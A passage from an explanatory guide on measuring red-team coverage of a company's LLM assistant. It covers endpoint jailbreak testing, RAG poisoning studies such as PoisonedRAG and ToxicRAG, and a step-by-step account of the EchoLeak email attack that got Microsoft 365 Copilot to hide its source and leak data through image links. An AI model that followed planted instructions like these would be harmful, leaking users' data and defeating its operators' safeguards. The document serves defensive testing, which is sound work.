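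Feng and colleagues describe the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that 1,000 attempts would break. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They still assume that repeated attempts at a given request are independent. Their method also needs some successes. If the curve were fitted to the wiki results, it would predict that no attack ever succeeds, so the cruder 3/*n* is more useful there.

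Finally, the bound depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the replies were. Many of one model's replies had just translated the request back into English. The company faces the opposite risk, that its judge will miss real successes. If it misses half of them, 100 apparent failures support a bound of 6%, not 3%.

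### Attempt coverage and success coverage

All the percentages given so far for the assistant measure attempt coverage, the share of units that the team properly attacked, whatever the result. Success coverage is the share in which at least one attack succeeded. In the company's exercise, attacks succeeded through the website chat and the model server, so success coverage is 2 of 20, or 10%. If the company repairs both and every attack fails when the team repeats its tests, success coverage falls to zero while attempt coverage stays at 30%.

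Published work often uses "coverage" to mean successful attacks. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes attacks on another. The system generates 20,000 prompts for each of 14 categories of harmful content, such as hate and privacy violations. A prompt counts as successful only if the target gives a harmful reply in all five attempts, and a category counts as covered only if more than 10% of its prompts succeed.

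Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 64.3% on this measure (9 of 14 categories), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 78.6% (11 of 14). The testers attacked all 14 categories in both cases, so the lower score means that Llama resisted the attacks better, not that it was tested less thoroughly. Hu and colleagues write that higher coverage indicates either a more effective attack or a less safe target.

Their other results show both causes. Training the attacking model on its earlier successes raised coverage of the same Llama model from 64.3% to 92.9%. When they left the attacking model untrained and made its prompts more varied and more like those of real users, coverage fell from 64.3% to 50%. They also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked, which reduced the original attack's average success rate from 21.1% to 13.7% after two rounds. A category stops counting as covered when its success rate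 falls below 10%, even if the testers work just as hard.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a similar score with six categories, among them data leaks, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A category counts if at least one attack gets a high enough score from their detector:

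*C* = (1/6) × *number of categories in which the highest score exceeds the threshold*

On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the full system found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. Without the requirement to cover the categories, it found 44, but in only two of them. The totals are close despite the large difference in coverage, which is a good reason to measure breadth as well as the number of vulnerabilities.

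Wei and colleagues require a score of at least 0.8, so an attack set must succeed in at least five of the six categories. No amount of testing could meet that requirement against a model that really was safe in two categories. The score also doesn't show whether a category with no successful attacks was tested thoroughly. Their human experts found nothing in one category, the manipulation of the model's reasoning, but they might have tried and failed or hardly tried.

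Success coverage is a reasonable way to compare attackers on a fixed target, and *AutoPI* (2026) uses it to compare attack techniques, but it doesn't measure what the company wants to know. The categories in these papers are also kinds of harm, not parts of a system. The 92.9% score in *Jailbreak-Zero* comes from attacks on the chat model alone, which would count as one unit in the company's inventory.

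### What to report

OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage for document sources, threats and access boundaries before testing, including the depth and scale of the tests. It says an untested ingestion path "is a finding, not an assumption of safety".

The minimum coverage requirement should name the specific units to test, because a team could meet a percentage alone by testing whatever was easiest to attack. Before the exercise, the router company required verified attacks on all six endpoints and all four document sources, with at least 100 attempts on each. It postponed testing the pre-trained components, which was its decision to make, but the report still has to list them as untested.

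The table shows the results for the six tested units. Attempt counts cover all threats, and the last column gives the success rate or, where no attempt succeeded, the 3/*n* bound.

| Unit | Threats tried | Attempts | Successes | Rate or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | 4 | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |
| Phone-app API | 2 | 400 | 0 | Up to 0.75% |
| Reseller API | 2 | 400 | 0 | Up to 0.75% |
| Staff console | 2 | 300 | 0 | Up to 1% |
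| Model server | 2 | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Wiki | 2 | 100 | 0 | Up to 3% |

With this table, the company's coverage statement could read as follows:

> The inventory lists 20 units, of which the team attacked and verified 6 (30%): 5 of 6 endpoints, 1 of 8 retrieval units and none of the 6 pre-trained components. It tried 14 of the 60 unit-threat pairs that apply (23%). If retrieval units and pre-trained components count double, coverage is 21%. Attacks succeeded through the website chat and the model server. The bounds on the attack success rate for the other four units assume independent attempts, a reliable judge and an attacker who uses the same mix of attacks as the team. For the wiki, the team used only 20 different posts, so the true bound may be as high as 14%. The exercise did not meet the company's minimum because four of the ten required units remain untested, and each is a finding.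 The team reached the old test API but did not attack it, attacked the ticket comments but has no evidence that the model received the attack, and did not touch the uploaded PDFs or the crawled supplier pages. It also did not test the indexing, the retriever, the permission filter, the prompt assembly or any pre-trained component against the threats listed for them, so the exercise provides no evidence that they are safe. Since the test, the company has changed the phone-app API and the job that copies forum posts to the wiki, which reduces current coverage to 4 of 20 units (20%). If the company replaces the chat model, it will treat all the results as out of date until the team repeats the tests.

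## Testing model endpoints

The router company has to test its phone-app API again because customers can now send photographs through it and the earlier results apply only to text. Endpoints are the easiest units to attack, since a tester needs little more than a valid key and a program that imitates the app, but a good test still takes some planning.

### Running the test

The team starts with the threats the company listed beside its inventory. Last time, the team tried only two of them on this endpoint. It now picks three: leaked customer data, an outage, and a false answer, such as a promise of a refund the company doesn't owe.

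Next, the team collects attacks from public repositories and from a testing tool, which usually includes its own set. OWASP tells testers to check that the collection covers the known strategies, such as overriding the system's instructions, confusing the model about its role, and encoding a request so that filters miss it. Testers also set aside attacks whose success the company could accept. For example, the router company could accept a rude poem about routers, but it keeps the attack on file in case it changes its mind.

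Generic attacks then need tailoring. OWASP gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot, where quoting a price could be the harmful output. A general-purpose attack set is unlikely to cover that, or a refund on a router, so the testers write their own refund requests and prepare photographs of router labels with an instruction printed among the serial numbers.

The testers give each attack its own detection method so that software can judge most of the replies. To detect leaked phone numbers, they create a fake customer with a unique number and search the replies for it. OWASP's test for this attack searches for any series of digits, which would raise constant false alarms here because replies about routers are full of model numbers and network addresses. Refund promises have no fixed wording, so a language model judges those replies and a person checks a sample. For the outage threat,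 the testers record response times and the length of each reply, because an answer that takes far too much computation may still look correct.

The testers send all attacks through the deployed API, with its filter and production settings. They send some attacks as single messages and spread others over 20 messages because, as OWASP warns, a model that withstands an attack on the first turn may fail by the tenth. They also vary the attacks with synonyms, encodings and changes of format. OWASP gives little credit for resisting these variations, since an attacker can easily produce them with the same tools. The test covers three threats, with 20 attacks per threat and ten attempts per attack, for a total of 600 attempts.

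Under OWASP's rule, a system fails the test only if the harm from a successful attack is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is, and testers should assume that attackers already know about it. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alarm, the company may accept the risk because its staff can respond in time. This leaves the company a lot of discretion, so its report should give the raw success rate as well as the verdict. Testers also need to send ordinary questions, because a filter that blocks every message would also stop every attack.

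The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that people testing by hand send their traffic through a proxy, a program between the tester and the system that can record every attack, and take screenshots when an attack succeeds. The company will need these records to repeat the attacks after it repairs the system.

### Attacking prompts and attacking the system

The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) separates attacks on individual prompts from attacks on the whole system. It does so because many attacks begin the same way whatever their goal, for example by getting the model to disregard its system prompt, and starting from scratch for each goal would be wasteful.

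Testing a model endpoint has three steps. Testers first try many known techniques, such as role-playing, without tailoring them to the system, and note which ones work. Automated tools help here, but the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that they report many false successes, so an expert has to check the results. Next, the testers work backwards from a harmful result to identify what the model would have to write to make a later part of the system misbehave, and design a prompt to produce that output. Finally, they send the prompt through the complete system to see whether the harm occurs.

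For the router company's website chat, the first step might show that role-playing gets the model to ignore its instructions. If the harmful result is the theft of an account number through an image address, the testers use the second step to look for a prompt that makes the model write such an address. In the third step, they test whether the message gets past the filter, whether the model writes the address, and whether the customer's browser loads the image. If the attack fails, the team should record where, because the company may later replace the component that stopped it.

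Testing individual prompts isn't quite the same as testing the bare model. A team could send a thousand generic prompts through the real app and still be on the first step, because it hasn't considered how the replies might affect the rest of the system. The institute makes a similar point about automated tools, which on their own assess only the risk from the prompt.

Other companies own some parts of the system, which limits what testers may do. The guide tells testers to avoid flooding a commercial service with queries if its licence limits how many they may send. If the safety filter's vendor forbids such a test, the router company should still count that threat in the total when it calculates coverage, and mark it as untested.

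The Japan AI Safety Institute still listed version 1.10 of the guide, from March 2025, as the latest in August 2026. The same three steps were already in version 1.00, which the institute published in September 2024. For the revision, the institute tried its method on a RAG system, and the newer text mentions that an attack may include steps other than typing a prompt, such as contaminating an internal knowledge store.

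### Testing the bare model instead

The router company can compare the two kinds of test directly because its model server accepts requests without the filter, the retrieved documents or the web page. In the earlier exercise, 40 of 500 attacks on this server succeeded. The team now sends the same 500 attacks through the website chat, and five succeed.

Five attacks worked on the website chat, and three of them had also worked on the model server. The other 37 attacks that had worked on the model server failed on the website chat. The filter blocked 29 of them, and the model refused the other eight, perhaps because the prompt there contains the company's instructions. The two new successes depend on the web page, which turns part of the reply into a link that a customer can click. Testing only the model server therefore gave a success rate eight times too high for the website chat and missed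 two of the five attacks that worked there.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published results from testing attacks on models that operate a web browser. The attacker adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the attack success rates Anthropic reported for four of its older models.

| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
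|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Testing Opus 4.5 without safeguards would have given a fair estimate of its attack success rate with the old safeguards, but not with the improved ones. Haiku did slightly better than the two Sonnet models without safeguards and slightly worse with the improved ones. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so this reversal could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to choose a model for a protected system based on unprotected results alone.

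### One endpoint, many configurations

The phone-app API is one line in the inventory, but the system behind it isn't always the same. Suppose the company is trying out a newer chat model on some customers. It also has separate system prompts for home and business customers, supports three languages, and plans to let some users check their warranty through a tool (a program that the model can call), which would need its own line in the inventory. Messages can contain text alone or text with a photograph, and an attack can arrive in the first message of a conversation or the twentieth.

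These choices give

2 models × 2 system prompts × 3 languages × 2 input types × 2 conversation lengths × 2 tool settings = 96 configurations

In the earlier exercise, the team made all 400 attacks on this endpoint as home customers, sending English text messages to the current model at the start of a conversation. These attacks covered one of 96 configurations. Testing all 96 at 100 attempts each would take 9,600 attempts per threat.

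A model can resist prompt injection in one configuration and be vulnerable in another, so testing only one can miss the vulnerability. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking enabled, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

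Software testers often deal with this problem through pairwise sampling. They don't test every full configuration, but choose a small set in which every setting appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. The reasoning is that a fault usually needs only one or two particular settings to appear. For the phone-app API, seven configurations are enough:

| | Language | Model | System prompt | Input | Message | Warranty tool |
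|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | New | Home | Text | 20th | Off |
| 2 | English | Current | Business | Text | First | On |
| 3 | English | Current | Home | Photograph | First | Off |
| 4 | Spanish | Current | Home | Text | First | Off |
| 5 | Spanish | New | Business | Photograph | 20th | On |
| 6 | Polish | Current | Home | Text | 20th | On |
| 7 | Polish | New | Business | Photograph | First | Off |

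These seven tests cover all 70 possible pairs of settings from different columns. Photographs, for example, appear with both models and in all three languages. At 100 attempts per test, the seven tests take 700 attempts for each threat, whereas testing every full combination would take 9,600.

The seven tests save work, but they cover only 127 of the 200 possible combinations of three settings, or about 64%. The team would miss a weakness that appears only when a Polish speaker sends a photograph late in a conversation, because its only Polish test with a photograph uses the first message. Software testers developed pairwise sampling for conventional programs, and it isn't clear that weaknesses in language models depend on only one or two settings as often as faults in those programs do.

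The team should report the results for each configuration separately. Suppose it makes 700 attempts and seven succeed, all in the Polish test with photographs. The overall success rate is 1%, but the rate in that configuration is 7%, and an attacker can choose to use it. The endpoint still counts as one tested unit, but the company can add that the team tested 7 of 96 configurations and every pair of settings.

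### What public benchmarks cover

Testers can use benchmarks, which are fixed public sets of tests, instead of writing every attack themselves. HarmBench has 510 kinds of harmful behaviour and 18 methods for getting a model to produce harmful content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, and AgentDojo has 629 cases in simulated settings such as an office and a bank.

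In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined how much these benchmarks cover together. They used a language model to extract every named attack from 932 papers dated 2023 to 2026, which produced 6,366 mentions. Many attacks had several names, and one well-known attack, GCG, appeared under 29. After merging these duplicates, the researchers had 2,521 groups, which they sorted into a catalogue of 507 attack types.

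The total of 507 should be read with care because the researchers wrote 106 of the entries themselves, from the security literature or by reasoning about threats, and no paper in their collection mentions those attacks. The total also includes 77 methods for finding attacks, some of which may be among the 106. One is GCG, which searches for strings of characters that make a model comply.

To measure coverage, the researchers placed all 507 entries in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets. An attack belongs in the first row if the harm lies in what the model writes, and in the second if the model has to do something, such as call a tool. The six columns are techniques, defined by the defence each one bypasses. Obfuscation, for example, bypasses input filters. In the table below, each number is a count of entries, and H, I and A mark the cells covered by HarmBench, InjecAgent and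 AgentDojo respectively.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

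The paper's three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most 6 of the grid's 24 cells. The researchers also checked AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which add none. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and neither shares a cell with HarmBench. This contradicts the paper's claim that the three main benchmarks do not overlap.

The same grid supports very different percentages.

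| Way of counting | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Without the partly covered cells | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Weighted by number of entries | 409 of 507 | 81% |
| Weighted, without the partly covered cells | 278 of 507 | 55% |
| Only cells that contain entries | 5 of 19 | 26% |

A cell is partly covered if a benchmark has only one to four methods for it and doesn't focus on it. Two of HarmBench's four cells are partly covered, and coverage is 17% without them. Weighting cells by their number of entries gives about 80%, because researchers have mostly studied the attacks that HarmBench tests. HarmBench's four cells hold 364 of the 507 entries, so any benchmark that covered them even partly would score well. Weighting also counts all 364 entries as covered by HarmBench, although it has just 18 methods. The researchers are right to prefer the count by cells, although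 it gives a cell with no entries the same weight as one with 125.

Five cells contain no entries. The researchers regard three as gaps in the literature and say that the other two would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. Leaving out all five barely changes the result, as the last row shows.

One of the empty cells is a bigger problem. The researchers say the literature contains no theft of information by indirect injection, yet they mark that cell as covered by two published benchmarks, and InjecAgent alone has 544 cases. They placed the catalogue's entries and the agent benchmarks by different procedures, and they probably filed similar thefts under hijacking because the model has to act to send the data. The boundaries between cells are also uncertain, since two experts who independently classified 115 attacks chose the same cell for 86% of them.

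The audit also leaves out the 414 types of training attack found in the papers, including poisoned data and backdoors, because they require a different model of the attacker. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure coverage of threats like those listed for the router company's six pre-trained components.

Palo Alto Networks sells red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free benchmarks are inadequate. However, the researchers released their catalogue and mapping for others to check, and they acknowledge that private test suites may cover more. Their most useful finding for a tester is that none of the six benchmarks measures service disruption, which is easy to verify. One published attack, OverThink, made models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning while their answers remained correct, so a benchmark that scores only the answers would not detect it.

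Running HarmBench through the website chat would test only one of the company's 20 units, no matter how many cells HarmBench covers. InjecAgent and AgentDojo could show how readily the chat model follows planted instructions, but they supply their own tools and data, so they would not test the company's wiki or tickets.

### What developers report about their own models

The company could also look at what model developers have already tested. Developers publish the results in system cards, which describe how a model behaved before its release and increasingly give separate figures for prompt injection through different input channels.

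For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports improved resistance in coding, computer use and browser use. An earlier Anthropic card, from early 2026, has headings for those three and for tool use, but none for documents retrieved from a company's own collection, though some of the tool tests may include such documents.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports direct and indirect injection separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against the Sol version, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Indirect attacks can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses, and an average over these routes can hide a weak one, just as an average over configurations can. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly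 more robust to prompt injection than Sol, and mentions tests in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. This is encouraging for anyone replacing Sol, but a comparison between models doesn't tell a buyer how often attacks through uploaded files succeed.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent attempt, the 3/*n* rule still gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. These are strong results that a company should consider when choosing a model, but they are much weaker evidence of how a different model would handle a photograph of a router label that reaches it through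 the company's own filter and prompt.

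## Testing the path from document to answer

The router company still has no valid test of its ticket comments, because the testers couldn't show that the model had ever received the comment they planted. To get one, they have to follow a comment through every stage between the ticket form and the answer.

The testers first work out who the victim would be. The permission filter should keep the planted comment from other customers, but support staff can ask about anyone's tickets through the staff console. The testers therefore file tickets as a customer and ask questions as an employee. They do this on a copy of the assistant with the same versions and settings, because a planted comment in the real index could turn up in an employee's ordinary work. OWASP accepts that testers may need a dedicated interface for such tests, as long as the planted text enters the system by the same route as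 any other untrusted data.

### Following a comment through five layers

OWASP divides a RAG system into five layers for penetration testing: ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and generation. At each layer, testers need to know whether the text they planted arrived and, if it didn't, what stopped it.

During ingestion, the assistant collects the tickets and extracts their text. A tester fills in the public form, describes a router that loses its connection after an update, and adds a comment containing a made-up marker word and a hidden instruction to end the answer with a link to a test page. If the marker appears in the extracted text, the comment has passed the first layer. If it doesn't, the import job may have skipped the ticket because it was still open, or the parser may have removed the hidden part. OWASP also advises sending malformed and oversized files by every available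 route, because one bad file might stop the import for everybody.

After indexing splits the text into chunks, the testers search the index for the made-up word and read the whole chunk that contains it. A comment can be indexed in full and still be useless to an attacker if the description of the fault is in one chunk and the instruction is in the next, because the retriever would probably select only the first. The testers also delete a ticket and check that its chunks disappear from the index and any cache. If the chunks remain, the company can't get rid of a poisoned document by deleting the original.

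To test retrieval, a tester logs in as an employee and asks about the fault in several wordings. The comment should appear in the log among the retriever's 30 chunks, then among the five that the reranker keeps. If it appears only in the first list, the reranker stopped the attack, and the company should know that before replacing the reranker. A comment written to rank first for one exact question would reveal little about this stage. OWASP tells testers to use documents that realistic questions would retrieve, and to try some less relevant ones too, because a reranker can move an unexpected chunk to the top.

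The testers then save the finished prompt and check that it contains the whole chunk. The template may shorten long chunks, which would remove an instruction at the end. It may also label the comment as reference material using markers that an attacker can copy. If he includes the closing marker in his comment, the text after it may look like the company's own instructions. OWASP also recommends forging a chunk's author, source or date to see whether the system trusts it more.

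The testers can judge the model from its answers only at this stage. They ask each question several times, look for the link in the answer, and open the page in a browser to see whether the link works. They also repeat the questions with a harmless version of the comment in the index, to avoid blaming the planted text for a mistake that the assistant makes anyway.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the testers plant 100 comments and ask one question about each.

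| Stage | Comments remaining | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | |
| Stored in the index | 90 | 90% |
| Included in the prompt | 36 | 40% |
| Followed by the model | 9 | 25% |

The success rate of the whole attack is the product of the three shares:

*success* = P(*ingested*) × P(*retrieved*, given *ingested*) × P(*followed*, given *retrieved*)

= 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.09

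Here "ingested" covers both ingestion and indexing, and "retrieved" means the chunk reached the prompt. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which an attacker tries to maximise the probability of retrieval multiplied by the probability that the model gives his chosen answer. It assumes the attacker can get his documents into the corpus. The router company can't assume this, so its formula also needs the probability of ingestion.

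A tester who pastes the comments into the prompt measures only the last factor and would report a success rate of about 25%, nearly three times the true rate. The 25% figure may be wrong even for comments that get retrieved, because the wording that helps retrieval may also change how likely the model is to follow them.

The opposite mistake is to plant a comment, see a harmless answer and conclude that the model resisted. In this example, 64 of the 100 comments never reached the model. If the other 36 had all failed, the 95% upper bound on the last factor would be about 8%. A tester who counted all 100 as attempts on the model would have put the bound at 3%.

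The separate factors also show how fragile a result is. Another assistant might have the same 9% success rate because 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Its model follows every planted instruction it receives, so only the low retrieval rate protects it. If a new embedding model raised that rate to 40%, the attack would succeed 36% of the time with the same language model.

The 9% applies to a single question. A comment has to enter the index only once, and as with the wiki posts, each further question about the same fault gives it another chance. If each of 20 questions has an independent 10% chance of success (0.4 × 0.25) once the comment is indexed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Multiplying this by the 90% chance of ingestion gives 79%. The true figure is probably lower, because similar questions tend to retrieve the same chunks and so succeed or fail together.

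### What laboratory attacks have measured

Most research on poisoned documents uses false statements, not hidden instructions, so the last factor is the chance that the model repeats the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point. In it, an attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, so that the retriever selects it, and another that makes the false claim. The attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 ordinary ones from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The attacker couldn't see the corpus or query the retriever or the language model, but the attack still produced the false answer for 97% of the questions.

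The size of the corpus matters less than it seems to, even when only five texts among 2.7 million are poisoned, because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question. If only one of those contains the correct answer, the planted texts can easily outnumber it.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by adding more texts with correct answers. They ran 13 attacks on five standard datasets and two enlarged versions of each, with GPT-4o mini as the main language model and five retrieved texts per question. On the original Natural Questions dataset, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Retrieval can't explain much of the drop, since planted texts still took nearly all five places. Zhang and colleagues think the likely reason is the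 change of language model, because Zou and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

The table compares PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). CorruptRAG-AK is designed for attackers who can plant only one text per question. The retrieval score (F1, maximum 1) combines the share of planted texts that the retriever found with the share of retrieved texts that were planted.

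| Version of Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG: retrieval score | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: retrieval score | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
| More correct texts | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

The extra texts weakened both attacks at two stages. The retriever selected fewer planted texts, and the model received more correct ones beside them. In the largest version, the two attacks had almost the same retrieval score and would have looked about equally dangerous in a retrieval test alone, but CorruptRAG-AK succeeded far more often because its texts were more persuasive.

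*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also limits the attacker to one document per question. In that document, the attacker admits that the old answer used to be correct, invents events that changed it, and names authorities that supposedly accept the new one. The attack succeeded for 61–91% of questions, depending on the dataset and model.

These rates are hard to compare with those for PoisonedRAG because the indexes were small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115–127 ordinary passages with 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the index was poison. Every question retrieved at least one planted document, but the retrieval measure counted any planted document, not just the one written for that question. Lu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also tested on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 ordinary documents, where ToxicRAG's success rate changed less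 with index size than that of another version of CorruptRAG.

Their results for MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions, are more informative because that index held 9,139 ordinary passages. The system retrieved a planted document for 88% of questions under PoisonedRAG and 66% under ToxicRAG, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded for 34–43% of questions and ToxicRAG for 61–63%. Dividing success by retrieval suggests that, when a planted document was retrieved, PoisonedRAG succeeded 39–49% of the time and ToxicRAG more than 90%. These rates are rough because of how the study counts retrieval and because it may have tested the two attacks on different samples of questions.

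The results may depend heavily on the samples used. In the main experiment, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of questions from Natural Questions against one version of Llama 3. In a later comparison of retrievers, it succeeded on 71% with apparently the same setup. This 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's five-point lead over the best competing attack on that model, so the ranking of the attacks is uncertain.

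### What changes in a deployed system

None of these rates can simply be copied into the company's report, because the experiments make assumptions that its assistant breaks.

| Laboratory assumption | The router company's assistant | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text goes straight into the index | The import job, parser and splitter may drop it or cut it in two | Ingested |
| The attacker knows the exact question | Employees and customers use their own words | Retrieved |
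| The retriever alone chooses the texts | The permission filter and the reranker may remove some of its choices | Retrieved |
| Few texts contain the correct answer | Manuals, help articles and old tickets may all describe the same repair | Retrieved and followed |
| The prompt holds little besides the question and the texts | The system prompt and labels may tell the model what to trust | Followed |
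| The attacker never sees the system's answers | Anyone can ask the public chatbot a question and then rewrite a forum post | All three |

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for some of these differences. Their attacks became less effective in multi-turn conversations, where the system used earlier messages to rewrite each question before searching. The planted texts matched the original question but not always the rewritten one. A system that searched only when it needed to was also harder to attack, since a planted text has no effect unless the system retrieves documents.

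Most, but not all, of the differences in the table make an attack harder. An attacker who can see the chatbot's answers can improve his text after each failure. The company may also have very little text on some subjects. If it launches a router with one short help article, a planted post about that router has almost no competition, much as in the original Natural Questions. The models in these experiments were small or are now old, and a newer one might be less likely to rely on planted text. The company therefore can't treat a published rate as an upper or lower limit and has to measure the three factors itself.

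### Filters tested on easy poison

A company might try to remove planted documents by filtering each retrieved text before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues found that most such filters did little, but TrustRAG, which also changes how the model answers, reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%.

A good result may depend on how researchers wrote the poison. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the complete target question at the start of every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, suspected that filters were detecting this question rather than the false claim. They examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight, including the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, used poison containing the question. Five others had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Two had no question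 in the poison, and they couldn't classify the remaining six from the published material.

Kumar and Sahaym then took PoisonedRAG's own texts and deleted only the question from the start of each. The retriever still selected 93% of them for the intended question, so the attack remained a threat. But the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%. A crude detector that mainly checked whether a text contained the question had caught every planted text before the change but missed 88% afterwards.

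Some filters are still useful. The first stage of TrustRAG missed only 7% of the texts without the question, though it also removed about 15% of the harmless ones. But it missed 83% when Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary ones. Each figure is based on 40 questions in a system without a reranker, and Kumar and Sahaym tested their own reconstruction of RAGuard. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the effect of deleting a single sentence is large enough to matter despite these limits.

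The router company's testers should therefore avoid copying their test question into the planted comment. They should also count how many harmless comments a filter removes, which 12 of the 21 evaluations didn't report for the settings they recommended.

### Defences where documents enter

Researchers have paid much more attention to planting poisoned documents than to keeping them out. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. Of the attack papers, 42 study attacks that begin with poisoned content entering the system before retrieval. Only four of the defence papers study defences that act mainly at that point, for example by checking where a document came from.

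Most published defences allow planted documents into the index, where they can affect every later question until someone removes them. A filter or a more cautious model may still stop a planted text after that point. However, these later defences often look for text that seems abnormal, and newer attacks use fluent text that resembles the rest of the corpus.

Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in what the attacker must know. In 31 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker doesn't need to know the question or the record in advance, but only two defence papers and one evaluation paper deal mainly with such attacks. Someone who plants a forum post usually has to work without this knowledge, since he can guess that customers will ask about lost connections but not how they will phrase the question.

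The counts depend on which papers the survey includes. Xu and colleagues began with 17,256 search records, used a language model to screen them, and had experts select 132 of the remaining 552 papers, with three added later. They also assigned each paper to one main stage, although some apply to several. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar research focus. Data poisoning was the largest category among the 152 papers reviewed, at 28.4%.

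This gap is a reason for testers to examine the controls on incoming content directly. Without involving the language model, the company can check whether a new forum account can get a post into the wiki on its first day, whether the index records who wrote each chunk, and how long a planted comment remains after someone reports it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. The vulnerability, named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), is a good example of an attack that crosses several layers.

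*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step from Aim's disclosure. The attacker emailed an employee instructions worded as an ordinary business request to her, so Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier didn't flag the email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about her work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. In the email, the attacker had instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could find into a web address in its answer, and not to mention the email.

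Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but the filter did not catch links written in a less common format. A link still needed a click, so the researchers had Copilot write an image address, which the browser loads automatically. The browser's list of approved sites blocked this. The researchers then found an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, and used it to send out the stolen data.

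The attack's success therefore also depended on a fourth factor, the chance that the data gets out once the model has followed the instruction. For the version that needed no click, this chance was zero until the researchers found the Teams service, even if the model obeyed. A test that stopped at the model's answer would not have shown whether the data could get out.

The table matches each step with the most similar unit in the router company's inventory and shows whether a team that only typed into the chat window could have found the weakness.

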